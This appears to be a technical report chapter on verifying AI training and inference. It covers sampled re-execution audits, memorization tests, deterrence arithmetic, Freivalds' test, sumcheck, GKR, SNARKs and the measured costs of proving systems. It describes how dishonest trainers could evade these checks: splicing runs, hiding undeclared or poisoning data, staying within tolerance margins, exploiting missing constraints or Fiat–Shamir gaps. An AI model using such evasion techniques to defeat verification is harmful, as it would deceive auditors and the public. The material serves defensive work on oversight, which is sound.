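A single false step can hide much of a training run. A trainer could report the first half of an honest run, jump to the weights of a secret run, and report honest training from there. An auditor who repeated the reported training would find a mismatch only at the jump. Choi and colleagues try to catch this with tests that take little enough compute to run on every stretch, so that the auditor can repeat only the stretches that look suspicious.

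The main test relies on short-term memorization. Just after a model has trained on some text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen, and the advantage then fades. For each stretch of training, the auditor takes 1 percent of the declared data and measures how well the checkpoints before and after the stretch predict it. If the record is accurate, the advantage is greatest at the checkpoint immediately after the stretch. The new tests add about 1.3 percent to the original run's computation.

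Choi and colleagues also limit how a trainer can fabricate a training history. They use a hash of the whole dataset to set both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one bit of one example changes both completely. The trainer must therefore fix all its data before it knows what the weights will be when each example is used, and can't craft an example to push them in a chosen direction.

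The researchers trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. In one simulated attack, they joined two separate runs. The weights jumped sharply at the join, and the second run showed no memorization of the data used before the join. When they spread the jump over several fake checkpoints, the weight changes looked smoother, but the memorization pattern disappeared. The tests also detected segments in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5 percent of the declared data.

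Undeclared data is harder to detect, because the auditor can't test for memorization of text it doesn't know about. The memorization test missed even a 50 percent addition to one segment. The extra training did move the weights further than expected, which could lead the auditor to repeat that segment. But a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and Choi and colleagues say that any efficient method is nearly certain to miss a change to a few data points. Their scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

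*OVIG* evaluated the memorization test against a stronger attack. The provider added a small change to each update, designed to alter the model's answers to 100 chosen inputs, and made it as large as the check would allow. With the memorization test as the only check, the attack changed 86 percent of the answers, as many as with no check.

### Checking while the run goes on

Liu and Sharma check steps during the run, so they don't need to store checkpoints for a later audit. Their system puts a small recording program on the trainer's machine. At every step, the program records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer values before and after the update. A number computed from this record then determines whether the step is checked. Each step has a 1 percent chance of being checked, and the trainer can't learn whether it will be until the record is fixed.

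If the step is chosen, the program restores the earlier state, runs the declared update again and compares the results. Otherwise it discards the earlier state. Each entry in the record is signed and linked to the one before. An outsider can later check the record with a single processor core and look up whether the run used a particular piece of text.

The program makes the weight fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashing the result. This is quick enough to do at every step. A change that leaves the fingerprint the same must alter many weights at once, so checking a random weight is more likely to reveal it. Liu and Sharma also trained a 100-million-weight model to evade the fingerprint, and found no way to change its behavior meaningfully without triggering detection or harming its normal performance.

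They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a 2-billion-weight model split across two H100s, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. Repeating 1 percent of the steps accounts for only about 1 percentage point of the extra time, so nearly all of it comes from recording and copying. The 19 percent slowdown is just under the 20 percent that Shavit thought trainers would resist.

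In tests with undeclared data spread evenly through the run, the system caught nearly every attack large enough to poison a model. Sampling is well suited to such attacks because they touch many steps. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 95 percent for 299 false steps and 63 percent for 100. A trainer who swapped in different weights at a single step would escape detection 99 percent of the time. The proven guarantee is even weaker for a change that the fingerprint misses.

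The outsider must also trust the recording program, which runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma use white-box cryptography, which scrambles the program's code so that someone who can read it still can't extract its secret keys. They assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behavior, copy its code for use elsewhere or alter it unnoticed, though they describe their protection of the surrounding Python software as "best-effort". If the assumption fails, the trainer can sign any record it likes, and the 1 percent checks are useless. That risk may be acceptable for their public leaderboard of research models, but a government with months to attack the program is a much tougher opponent. Liu and Sharma suggest running the recording program in a zkVM, which would be more secure but slower.

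### False alarms

Repeating more stretches also makes the auditor more likely to accuse an honest trainer. If an honest stretch fails the check with probability a, the chance of at least one false alarm in s stretches is 1 − (1 − a)ˢ. With a = 0.1 percent and s = 299, that chance is 26 percent.

The safest remedy is to require exact matches and use the deterministic software described earlier, so that repeating an honest run gives identical results. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps of models with 7 to 14 billion weights on the same type of chip, and every step matched to the last bit.

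*OVIG* tolerates small differences so that the auditor can use different chips from the trainer's. After repeating a stretch, the auditor calculates gradients on the same batch from its own end state and from the trainer's, and compares them. Gradients show how each weight would change at the next update. Tests on ten types of GPU set the normal range of differences, which OVIG triples as a safety margin. In the stretches the auditor repeated, this check caught every shortcut tested, such as dropping part of a batch or calculating at lower precision. Attacks designed to stay inside the margin passed, but they had to be so small that none changed the targeted answers. When the check instead used the distance between weights, every targeted attack on the 4-billion-weight model succeeded with stretches of 2,000 steps.

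When OVIG reused its limits on other datasets, chips and settings, an average of 0.055 percent of honest stretches failed, and 1.1 percent in the worst case. One of its recommended settings checks 25 of 500 stretches, which would give an honest provider about a 1.4 percent chance of a false alarm at the average rate and 24 percent at the worst. OVIG withholds payment and takes part of the provider's deposit after a single failure, so the limits need to fit the job closely.

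Loosening the tolerance to protect honest trainers also makes forgery easier. For one type of network, Nguyen and colleagues had to allow errors of up to 84 percent of the distance the weights moved during a stretch, because the GPU's results varied so much. One forged stretch passed because the forger had actually computed the first 35 of its 50 steps. An auditor could instead keep the tolerance tight and investigate any failure before imposing a penalty, for instance by repeating the stretch on the type of chip the trainer used.

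### When a small risk of exposure is enough

Shavit and Choi et al. both assume that a trainer will cheat only if it expects to go unnoticed. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. Even a low chance of detection may deter a trainer that has a lot to lose.

Suppose a developer gains G if its cheating succeeds and loses L if the auditor detects it, which happens with probability q. Cheating loses more than it gains on average if q·L is greater than (1 − q)·G, so the loss must exceed (1 − q)/q times the gain. That is about a twentieth of the gain when q is 95 percent, and 19 times the gain when q is 5 percent. A large developer that risks its license or its main customers for a small saving might well face a loss 19 times the gain.

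*OVIG* requires the provider to put down a deposit, which it loses if it is caught cheating. For its million-step fine-tuning job, the deposit would have to be about $2,436 if the auditors sampled 1 percent of the stretches, $493 at 5 percent and $256 at 10 percent. No deposit is large enough to make honesty the better choice unless the chance of catching a cheat is higher than the chance of punishing an honest provider by mistake.

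The risk of being caught also grows for a trainer that cheats repeatedly. With a 5 percent chance of detection per run, a trainer that cheats on 14 runs is more likely than not to be exposed. Shavit adds that auditors can keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. The trainer then has to commit to its record without knowing how the auditor will examine it, and may overestimate the risk.

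Deterrence is weakest when cheating takes only a few false steps, because sampling will probably miss them. If a trainer needs just one false step in a million, 299 samples give the auditor a 0.03 percent chance of finding it. To deter the trainer, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 3,300 times the gain from cheating. A fine could be that large if the trainer skipped a few batches to save a few hundred dollars, but hardly if the trainer put a backdoor in a model that millions of people use.

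## How can a proof be cheaper to check than the computation?

A thorough check can take much less computation than the work it verifies, even when that work is matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network. An auditor who instead re-runs a sample of the steps must include nearly all of them to be confident of catching a single false one.

### Freivalds' test

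Suppose a trainer multiplies two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, A and B, and reports the product C. Each of C's 100 million entries is a sum of 10,000 products, so recomputing C takes about 2 trillion multiplications and additions.

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much quicker test. The auditor picks a random vector x, a list of 10,000 numbers, and calculates Bx, then A(Bx), then Cx. If C is the true product, A(Bx) and Cx are equal. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes about 2 × 10⁸ operations, so the three multiplications take about 6 × 10⁸, which is about 3,300 times fewer than recomputing C.

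A small case shows how the test catches an error:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    AB = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

Suppose the trainer reports 51 instead of 50, and the auditor picks x = (1, 2). Then Bx is (17, 23) and A(Bx) is (63, 143), but Cx is (63, 145), so the auditor rejects C. With x = (1, 0) the auditor would have missed the error, because the wrong entry would have been multiplied by zero.

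A wrong product has at least one wrong entry. If every number in x is fixed except the one that multiplies that entry, at most one value of the remaining number makes the errors in the row cancel out. When the auditor picks each number at random from 0 and 1, a wrong product therefore passes at most half the time, and 20 independent tests reduce the chance to about one in a million.

A single test is much less likely to miss an error when its random values are picked from a larger set. Cryptographers usually work in a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where results wrap around after p − 1. *Maverick* (2026), a design for private and verifiable use of language models, puts the chance that a wrong product passes at no more than one divided by the number of values in the field. If p is about 2⁶¹, that chance is less than one in 10¹⁸.

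*Maverick* notes that the test saves nothing when the computation multiplies a matrix by a single vector, because the check then takes as many operations as the product. The savings on real chips are also smaller than the operation counts suggest, because GPUs are much less efficient at multiplying a large matrix by a thin one than at multiplying two large ones. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the test on an H100 with ten random vectors at once and 32-bit numbers. It took 185 percent as long as the multiplication for matrices of size 1,024, 8.1 percent for size 4,096 and 0.48 percent for size 32,768. In a 16-bit format common in training, the test took 2.69 percent as long at the largest size, so h in the cost formula is 0.027 for that operation, compared with 1 for repeating it.

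Rounding complicates the test because floating-point arithmetic leaves a small difference between A(Bx) and Cx even when C is correct. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) accepts differences up to three times the largest one measured for correct products of the same size and precision. In one case this limit was about 0.0006, so the test accepted a correct product, which gave 0.0003, and rejected a product with one flipped bit, which gave 0.002. But a cheat can hide changes below the limit. When *Kernel Contracts* altered one entry by half of its detection threshold, the test missed the change in all 40 trials.

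The auditor must also keep x secret until the trainer has committed to C. Alpay and Başaran show that an adversary who knows x in advance can pass the check with a product that is wrong by 50 percent, even if four separate machines run the check. They solve this by calculating x from a hash of the claimed output, so any change to C also changes x. Most modern proofs depend on this technique, called the Fiat–Shamir transformation.

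### Checking a sum without adding it up

Freivalds' test requires the auditor to hold all three matrices. To check a whole network this way, the auditor would need every intermediate result and weights that the trainer may want to keep secret. Most other computations have no such shortcut. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, note that a record of every intermediate value would prove a result, but reading it all would take as much work as running the program.

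The sumcheck protocol, which dates from around 1990, is a way for a prover to convince an auditor of a sum's value without the auditor adding up the terms. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a textbook on the subject, uses this formula as an example:

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

There are eight ways to set the three variables to 0 or 1, and the eight values of g add up to 12. To prove this total, the prover leaves x₁ as a variable, adds up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, and sends the auditor the resulting polynomial. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, then picks a random number for x₁. The polynomial's value at that number becomes the claimed total of a smaller sum, with x₁ fixed. They do the same for x₂ and x₃, and then the auditor calculates g once for itself.

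The table compares an honest prover with one that claims a total of 13. The auditor's random numbers are 2, 3 and 6, kept small for readability.

| | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 12 | 13 |
| Polynomial for x₁ | 8x₁³ + 2x₁ + 1 | 8x₁³ + 3x₁ + 1 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Its value at x₁ = 2 | 69 | 71 |
| Polynomial for x₂ | 34 + x₂ | 35 + x₂ |
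| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 34 + 35 = 69 | 35 + 36 = 71 |
| Its value at x₂ = 3 | 37 | 38 |
| Polynomial for x₃ | 16 + 5x₃ | 16 + 6x₃ |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 16 + 21 = 37 | 16 + 22 = 38 |
| Its value at x₃ = 6 | 46 | 52 |
| Auditor's own value of g(2, 3, 6) | 46 | 46 |

Each false polynomial passes its immediate check, but the cheating prover then has to defend another false total. The prover escapes detection only if a random number lands on a point where the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so with v variables and a field of q values, the chance of escape is at most vd/q. Thaler says practical systems often use fields of 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶ values, which would make the chance here at most 9 in 2¹²⁸.

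Each extra variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The prover still has to go through all the terms, but their number halves with every round, so the prover's total work is only about twice that of the first round.

### Checking a computation layer by layer

To use sumcheck on a computation, the prover must first turn the computation's numbers into polynomials. For example, a table with the entries 3 and 7 becomes the line 3 + 4x, which equals 3 at x = 0 and 7 at x = 1. If a cheating prover changes the 7 to 8, the line becomes 3 + 5x. At x = 1,000, its value is 5,003 instead of 4,003, and the two lines agree only at x = 0. Likewise, a polynomial in 30 variables can represent a table of a billion numbers, and changing one entry changes the polynomial's value at almost every point. An auditor can therefore tell two tables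 apart, with near certainty, by comparing their polynomials at one random point.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built on this in 2008 with a protocol called GKR, after their initials. It treats a computation as layers of additions and multiplications, called gates, that take their inputs from the previous layer. The prover first claims an output. The auditor then picks a random point on the output layer's polynomial, and the polynomial's value there is a sum over gates in the previous layer. Sumcheck turns the claim about that sum into a claim about the previous layer's polynomial at a random point. (Each gate has two inputs, so this produces claims about two points, which a short extra exchange merges into one.) The two parties work backward through the layers until they reach a claim about the original input, which the auditor can check itself.

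In GKR, one false gate changes the layer's polynomial at almost every point, so the auditor is about as likely to catch one false gate as a million. Thaler warns that people often mistake GKR's check for checking one random gate per layer, which could easily miss a single false gate, just as sampling training steps could miss a single false step.

The auditor's work grows with the size of the input, plus the number of layers times the logarithm of the computation's size. For a trillion operations in 1,000 layers, the second term is about 1,000 × 40, or 40,000, times a small constant. The work stays this small only if the gates are connected in a regular pattern, so that the auditor can evaluate a formula for the pattern instead of reading a list of the connections. Matrix multiplication has such a pattern.

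The prover in the original protocol did far more work than the computation required. Later improvements made the prover's work grow almost in proportion to the size of the computation. Walfish and Blumberg estimate that, for the most suitable computations, the prover does 10 to 100 times as much work as running the computation.

### Proofs an auditor barely has to read

GKR's auditor must exchange messages with the prover and read the whole input, which for a training run includes all the data. Another line of research led to proofs that an auditor can check by reading very little. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) showed how to rewrite the record of a computation so that the time to check it grows only with a power of the logarithm of its length. The paper describes one reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" with unreliable software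 and untested hardware, a setup in which only the small checking program would have to be trustworthy.

The prover encodes the record with a lot of redundancy, much as the lines above extended a two-entry table to thousands of points. An error in one place then affects a large part of the encoding, and the auditor can find it by reading a few random positions. Cryptographers call such an encoding a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. The later PCP theorem implies that the auditor needs to read only three randomly chosen bits for a test. One test has only a moderate chance of catching a false proof, so the auditor repeats it with new random positions.

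The encoded record was far too long to be practical. According to Walfish and Blumberg, early versions would have taken thousands of years to generate and check, and storing them would have required more bits than there are atoms in the universe. The auditor also couldn't simply ask the prover for the bits at certain positions, because the prover could invent answers to suit the questions.

In 1992 Joe Kilian solved the security problem with a Merkle tree. The prover publishes a root over the encoded record, the auditor chooses positions, and the prover opens them. An audit of training steps uses the same "commit, then sample" procedure, but here the encoding makes a small sample enough to detect even a single error.

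Silvio Micali then removed the need for the auditor to take part. The prover hashes the root and uses the result to choose the positions, which is the Fiat–Shamir transformation again. As a result, Micali wrote in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, "every computation possesses a short certificate vouching for its correctness". Anyone can check this certificate later, whereas an interactive proof convinces only the person who chose the random numbers, since anyone else might suspect that the prover knew them in advance.

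But without an auditor, a cheating prover can make as many attempts as it likes in private. If the hash selects positions that expose the error, the prover changes an irrelevant detail, gets a new root and tries again. If each attempt has a one-in-20 chance of success, the prover will need 20 attempts on average. A 95 percent chance of detection is therefore too low here, though it may deter a trainer from cheating in a sampled audit, where every failure has consequences. Designers aim for a chance of success of around 2⁻¹²⁸ per attempt, which they call 128 bits of security.

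### How modern succinct proofs work

Most practical systems combine encoding, commitments and random challenges to produce a succinct proof, or SNARK. The prover takes these steps:

1. It writes the program as equations over a finite field.
2. It runs the program and records every intermediate value. Cryptographers call this record the witness.
3. It represents the witness as polynomials and publishes a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes a polynomial and lets the prover later prove its value at any point.
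4. It proves that the witness satisfies the equations, often with sumcheck, using hashes of its earlier messages as the random challenges.
5. It opens the commitments at the few random points where the auditor needs a value.

The auditor reads only the commitments, the short messages and the opened values, not the witness. Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, says most of the prover's work is committing to data and proving that the committed data is well formed. The fastest systems use sumcheck to reduce both kinds of work.

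Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations, but a neural network also uses non-linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Writing ReLU as equations in a finite field takes many steps, so provers usually use a table of every permitted input and its output, and a lookup argument to prove that each input-output pair in the computation appears in the table.

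One method first combines each pair into a single number. Suppose the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the computation used 4, 4 and 9. The prover commits to how often it used each entry, in this case 0, 2 and 1 times. The auditor can then test the following equation at a random value of z:

1/(z − 4) + 1/(z − 4) + 1/(z − 9) = 0/(z − 1) + 2/(z − 4) + 1/(z − 9)

If the prover had used 5, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(z − 5), and no set of counts on the right could match it. Both sides are sums, so the prover can use sumcheck to prove them. A full table for 8-bit inputs needs only 256 rows, but one for 32-bit inputs would need 4.3 billion, which is one reason provers prefer low-precision numbers.

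### What zero knowledge adds

A succinct proof isn't necessarily private. Each value that the prover opens reveals something about the witness, which may include the trainer's weights and data. Allen and colleagues note that people who work on blockchains often say "zero-knowledge" when they mean only that a proof is short.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. For example, the prover can commit to a random polynomial and mix it into the real one before the sumcheck begins. The prover's messages then look random, but the totals still have to match. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if somebody without the secrets could have produced a convincing imitation of everything the auditor sees, because then the auditor can't have learned the secrets from it.

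Thaler gives the example of Alice, who publishes the hash of a password and later proves that she knows the password without revealing it. A trainer could likewise publish a commitment to its weights and prove that a particular answer came from them, or commit to its data and prove that a training step used it. The auditor would not receive the weights or the data. Full re-execution, by contrast, requires the trainer to let somebody run its complete training record.

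Some information still becomes public, because the auditor must usually know the program, which may reveal the model's design, its size and the length of the run. A zero-knowledge proof also covers only what the auditor thought to check. The auditor can't notice a suspicious file by chance, as someone repeating the run with full access to the data might.

### Moving the work to one prover

Freivalds' test reduces the total work of verification because the trainer does nothing extra and the auditor does far less work than repeating the multiplication would take. A succinct proof usually increases the total work but shifts it to one prover, and any number of auditors can then check the proof with little computation.

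That tradeoff suits Ethereum, with its thousands of nodes, better than an audit by a few governments. If five governments each repeated a computation that takes C operations, they would add 5C operations, while generating one proof with an overhead factor of 1,000 would add 1,000C.

An audit might still use proofs for other reasons. The auditor doesn't need a cluster of GPUs, and the trainer can keep its secrets. If the program uses whole-number arithmetic, two chips also don't need to round in the same way, because the auditor never repeats the run. The trainer has to supply the computing power to produce the proof.

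### When the security assumptions fail

Cryptographers call a proof system sound if a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing. Interactive GKR is sound no matter how much computing power the prover has. SNARKs are sound only against provers with limited computing power, so Thaler calls such systems "arguments" rather than proofs. With a SNARK, proofs of false claims that pass the check may exist, but finding one should take an infeasible amount of computation.

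How well this holds depends on the type of commitment. Some systems use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Some of these also need a trusted setup, in which somebody generates secret numbers and then destroys them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Hash-based systems avoid both problems, but many of them relied on unproven conjectures to keep their proofs small.

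In a hash-based system, the prover commits to a table of a polynomial's values, and the auditor reads random entries to test that the table comes from a polynomial of low degree. The number of entries it must read depends on how easily a false table could pass. In a typical setup, where the table is twice as long as the data it encodes, each random entry added about one bit of security under the conjecture, but only about half a bit under the best proven result. An auditor that read 100 entries would therefore have about 100 bits of security if the conjecture held, but could prove only about 50.

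In 2025 researchers disproved some of these conjectures. Kadianakis says that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have 80, so forging a proof would take about a million times fewer attempts. Bitcoin's miners make roughly 10²¹ hashes a second. If an attempt took no more work than a hash, they would need about 40 years to make 2¹⁰⁰ attempts and about 20 minutes to make 2⁸⁰. A real attempt may take much more work. Disproving a conjecture doesn't by itself provide a way to forge proofs, but it removes the reason for relying on the higher figure.

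Designers can compensate by having the auditor read more entries, which makes the proof larger. The Ethereum Foundation built a tool called soundcalc, which estimates each zkVM's security from the latest known bounds. The Foundation asked development teams to reach 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026, as a step toward its 128-bit goal.

The usual security proof for the Fiat–Shamir transformation also assumes that the hash function gives perfectly random answers, but a real hash function is a fixed program that other programs can run. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this gap to attack a standard proof system based on GKR. They built a program for which they could produce an accepted proof of a false output. They could also rewrite any program so that it behaved exactly as before but allowed such false proofs. In an audit, the trainer usually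 writes the program, so the auditor should insist on inspecting the code or choose a proof system designed to resist the attack.

### When the equations leave something out

A proof system can be perfectly sound and still accept a false result if the programmer forgot an equation. Low-precision networks provide a simple example. After multiplying and adding, they often divide the result by a fixed number, such as 256, to bring it back into range. Dividing 1,000 by 256 gives 3, with a remainder of 232. A programmer might write this as:

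1,000 = 256 × quotient + remainder

The remainder must also lie between 0 and 255. If the programmer leaves out that condition, a dishonest prover can claim a quotient of 50 and a remainder of −11,800. The equation still holds, so the proof passes, and the next layer receives 50 instead of 3. By repeating this, the prover could steer the network toward an answer of its choice.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find this mistake, because unmodified software always calculates the right remainder and produces a valid proof. To find it, a tester has to try to prove something false. In 2019 the developers of Tornado Cash, a service for making private payments on Ethereum, found that a library they used had omitted a constraint from a hash calculation. Anyone who noticed could have forged withdrawals, so the developers used the flaw to move users' money to safety.

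A zkVM lets programmers write ordinary code and uses one set of equations for all of it, which reduces the risk of introducing a new mistake with each new program. But a mistake in those shared equations affects every program. A proof forged by exploiting it passes the same check as an honest one, so the auditor has no reason to suspect it. As a precaution, the auditor can also re-run randomly chosen parts of the computation, though this can miss cheating in the parts that weren't chosen.

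### The program proved and the program meant

Even a complete and secure proof covers only what Xia and colleagues call "the encoded relation", meaning the exact equations the prover and auditor agreed on. Those equations may not describe the computation the auditor cares about. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured used models converted from floating-point to whole-number or fixed-point form. A proof about the converted model doesn't establish what the original would have answered, and the two models may choose different tokens when the choice is close.

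The same problem arises in other methods of verifying neural networks. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking floating-point computations, cites research showing that proofs based on exact real numbers can certify a network that fails when a computer runs it with rounding. An auditor can avoid the mismatch by requiring the trainer to deploy the same whole-number model used in the proof. The trainer could instead prove the floating-point operations, including the rounding, but this takes many more equations.

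A checker that reads only a few bits won't notice a small change to the claim itself, so it might accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement. In 1991, Babai and colleagues therefore required the claim to be encoded with redundancy as well. In a modern system, the auditor should compare the commitments named in the proof with the ones it expects for the program, the weights and the data. Otherwise a trainer could submit a valid proof about a smaller model.

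The agreed program may also fail to do what it was meant to do. Allen and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants a car to stop at stop signs. A proof can show that the car's software ran correctly on the camera images, but not that the software recognizes every stop sign or that the images were genuine. A trainer's proof has the same limits. Suppose a program is meant to remove forbidden documents from the training data but only searches for an outdated list of file names. The trainer can prove that the program ran as written even if the documents remain in the data under new names.

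## What does it cost to prove AI training and inference?

In the best published system for proving AI inference, the proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much computation as the inference. For training, the overhead factor h is about 1,000, and developers have reached that figure only for a limited kind of fine-tuning. Nobody has published a proof of a complete pretraining step for a model with billions of weights.

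### Proofs of inference

The first systems for language models proved a single forward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that ZKML, an early example, took about an hour to prove a pass through a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. In 2024 zkLLM proved a pass over 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-weight model in 803 seconds on one A100. An A100 working at half its rated speed would run the pass itself in about a third of a second, so proving it took around 2,400 times as long (h ≈ 2,400).

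A model that writes 500 tokens performs 500 forward passes, and proving each one separately would repeat most of the work. Newer systems wait until the answer is complete and prove the whole sequence at once. Xia and colleagues collected most of the figures below from the systems' developers. The last row comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

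| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One A100 | 0.39 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Server CPU | 0.68 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Server CPU | 0.34 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Server CPU | 0.70 s |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | Server CPU | 0.30 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 | 0.019 s |
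| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 | 0.009 s |

The systems differ in security level, number format and length of text, so small gaps between rows mean little. Xia and colleagues repeated one DeepProve test on their own server and got 57 tokens a minute, close to the 64 that DeepProve's developers reported.

FlashProve is a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with researchers from several other organizations. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. The model Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, and the prover only has to handle those. The provider commits to the weights once, which takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.

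According to Pogorelec, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model on eight H100s, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) specifies that this comparison is with prefill, in which a model reads text all at once. The overhead should be lower compared with writing an answer, which uses chips less efficiently. At $2 an hour for an H100, FlashProve's 110 tokens a second works out to about $5 per million tokens.

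Checking a proof for a 1,024-token request takes 17 to 21 seconds on ordinary processors, longer than the roughly nine seconds the GPU needs to generate it. But the client downloads only a 6.5-megabyte commitment and a proof of about 19 megabytes, and doesn't need the model's weights or a GPU. The developers also wrote a slower checking program in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proved that it accepts only statements covered by their security theorem. Both programs gave the same result on every test proof.

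Song points out that FlashProve proves an integer version of the model, so an honest provider that serves the original floating-point model sometimes can't prove the answer it sent.

In August 2026, the startup Attestable reported proving 53 tokens a second on the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model. Checking the proof takes less than a second. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes the company's technical post, which says that its software converts all matrix multiplications to whole numbers and keeps the non-linear functions in floating point. The proof therefore covers a modified version of Gemma 4. It is also limited to texts of at most 16,000 tokens, one-sixteenth of the model's normal limit.

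Attestable's speed is close to FlashProve's after adjusting for model size. FlashProve handles about 1.9 trillion weights a second (110 × 17 billion), and Attestable about 1.6 trillion (53 × 31 billion). But Attestable's post didn't name its proof system or give the settings that determine its security, and in mid-August outsiders had no software to repeat the test.

These speeds are new. In a talk summarized in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how his group and others had been narrowing the speed gap between proving and inference over the previous two years. Proving leading models' answers in real time looks increasingly plausible within a few years.

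A proof of this kind shows that an answer came from the weights the provider committed to, so its value depends on which weights those are. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's design and number of weights but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model. The proof still passes, although the provider has done little of the computation that the model's size suggests.

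### Proofs of training steps

Training is harder to prove than inference because each step adds a backward pass and an optimizer update, and there are many steps. An early system, zkDL, covered the training of image classifiers with tens of millions of weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another early system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes of proving per step for VGG-11, a small image classifier. At that rate, a million steps would take one prover more than 28 years.

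VeriLoRA was the first system to prove fine-tuning steps for language models with billions of weights. It covers LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set added alongside them. Proving a single step took 122 to 249 seconds on an 80-gigabyte A100 GPU for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as running the step without a proof.

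Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves on a 7-billion-weight model. Proving a training step took 38 seconds with 64 tokens of text and 253 seconds with 2,048. They reported that the longer proof took 11,100 times as long as the same step without proof, which implies that the step took 0.023 seconds. A complete step can't be that fast. With frozen weights, it needs at least four operations per weight for each token, or 5.7 × 10¹³ in total, which would take an A100 0.18 seconds even at its full rated speed. The baseline probably covered only part of the model. Proving takes less than 1,400 times as long as a complete step, in line with the developers' figure.

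(The same study's ratio for zkLLM seems to err in the opposite direction. It gives 249 times for one layer, but the implied baseline of 0.19 seconds is about what an A100 needs for all 32 layers. Proving the whole model would take 25.5 minutes, roughly 8,000 times the plain pass.)

Checking VeriLoRA's proof of the 2,048-token step took 39.7 seconds. An auditor with an A100 and access to the weights could repeat the step in less than one second, so this proof saves the auditor no computation and is useful only for keeping the weights and data private. VFT, another fine-tuning system, reports checking times below 0.2 seconds and proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four 80-gigabyte GPUs, but doesn't give the size of the model. It can also combine the proofs of many steps into one certificate.

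### Why a proof takes so much computation

AI chips get their speed from circuits that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A prover has to redo the model's calculations in a finite field, whose numbers are 31 to 64 bits long in newer systems and about 256 bits long in systems based on elliptic curves. A chip has to do several smaller multiplications to complete one 256-bit multiplication. Until very recently, provers also didn't use Tensor Cores.

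The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, including those an ordinary run discards within milliseconds. For one LoRA step of a 7-billion-weight model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software processes one layer at a time.

The prover must also commit to all this data, either by encoding and hashing it or by combining it with millions of points on an elliptic curve. One hash-based scheme took 463 seconds on a fast server processor to commit to and prove a single polynomial with 268 million coefficients, which is only 1.1 gigabytes of data.

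Memory often determines which models a system can handle. In Xia and colleagues' tests, a LoRA step for a 13-billion-weight model did not fit on a 40-gigabyte A100 but ran on an 80-gigabyte one. DeepProve needed 260 gigabytes of the host computer's memory for a model with only 270 million weights and a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

No single improvement would remove most of the proving time. In VeriLoRA, opening commitments took 47 percent of the proving time for a short text and 26 percent for a long one. In a test of another prover on one block of a language model, commitments took at most 5.5 percent of the time and sumcheck at least 80 percent. Speeding up one part can therefore save little time overall. The Chimera system ran sumcheck eight times as fast but completed whole proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Four successive improvements by Xia and colleagues to zkLLM's software cut the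 proving time only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

Pretraining would also take more work to prove than LoRA fine-tuning because every weight changes at every step. The prover would need a new commitment to the weights for each step it proved, and it would have to prove an update to every weight instead of only the small set that LoRA adds. With LoRA, the frozen weights need only one commitment, which took VeriLoRA 156 to 554 seconds.

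### Why fast Ethereum proofs don't carry over

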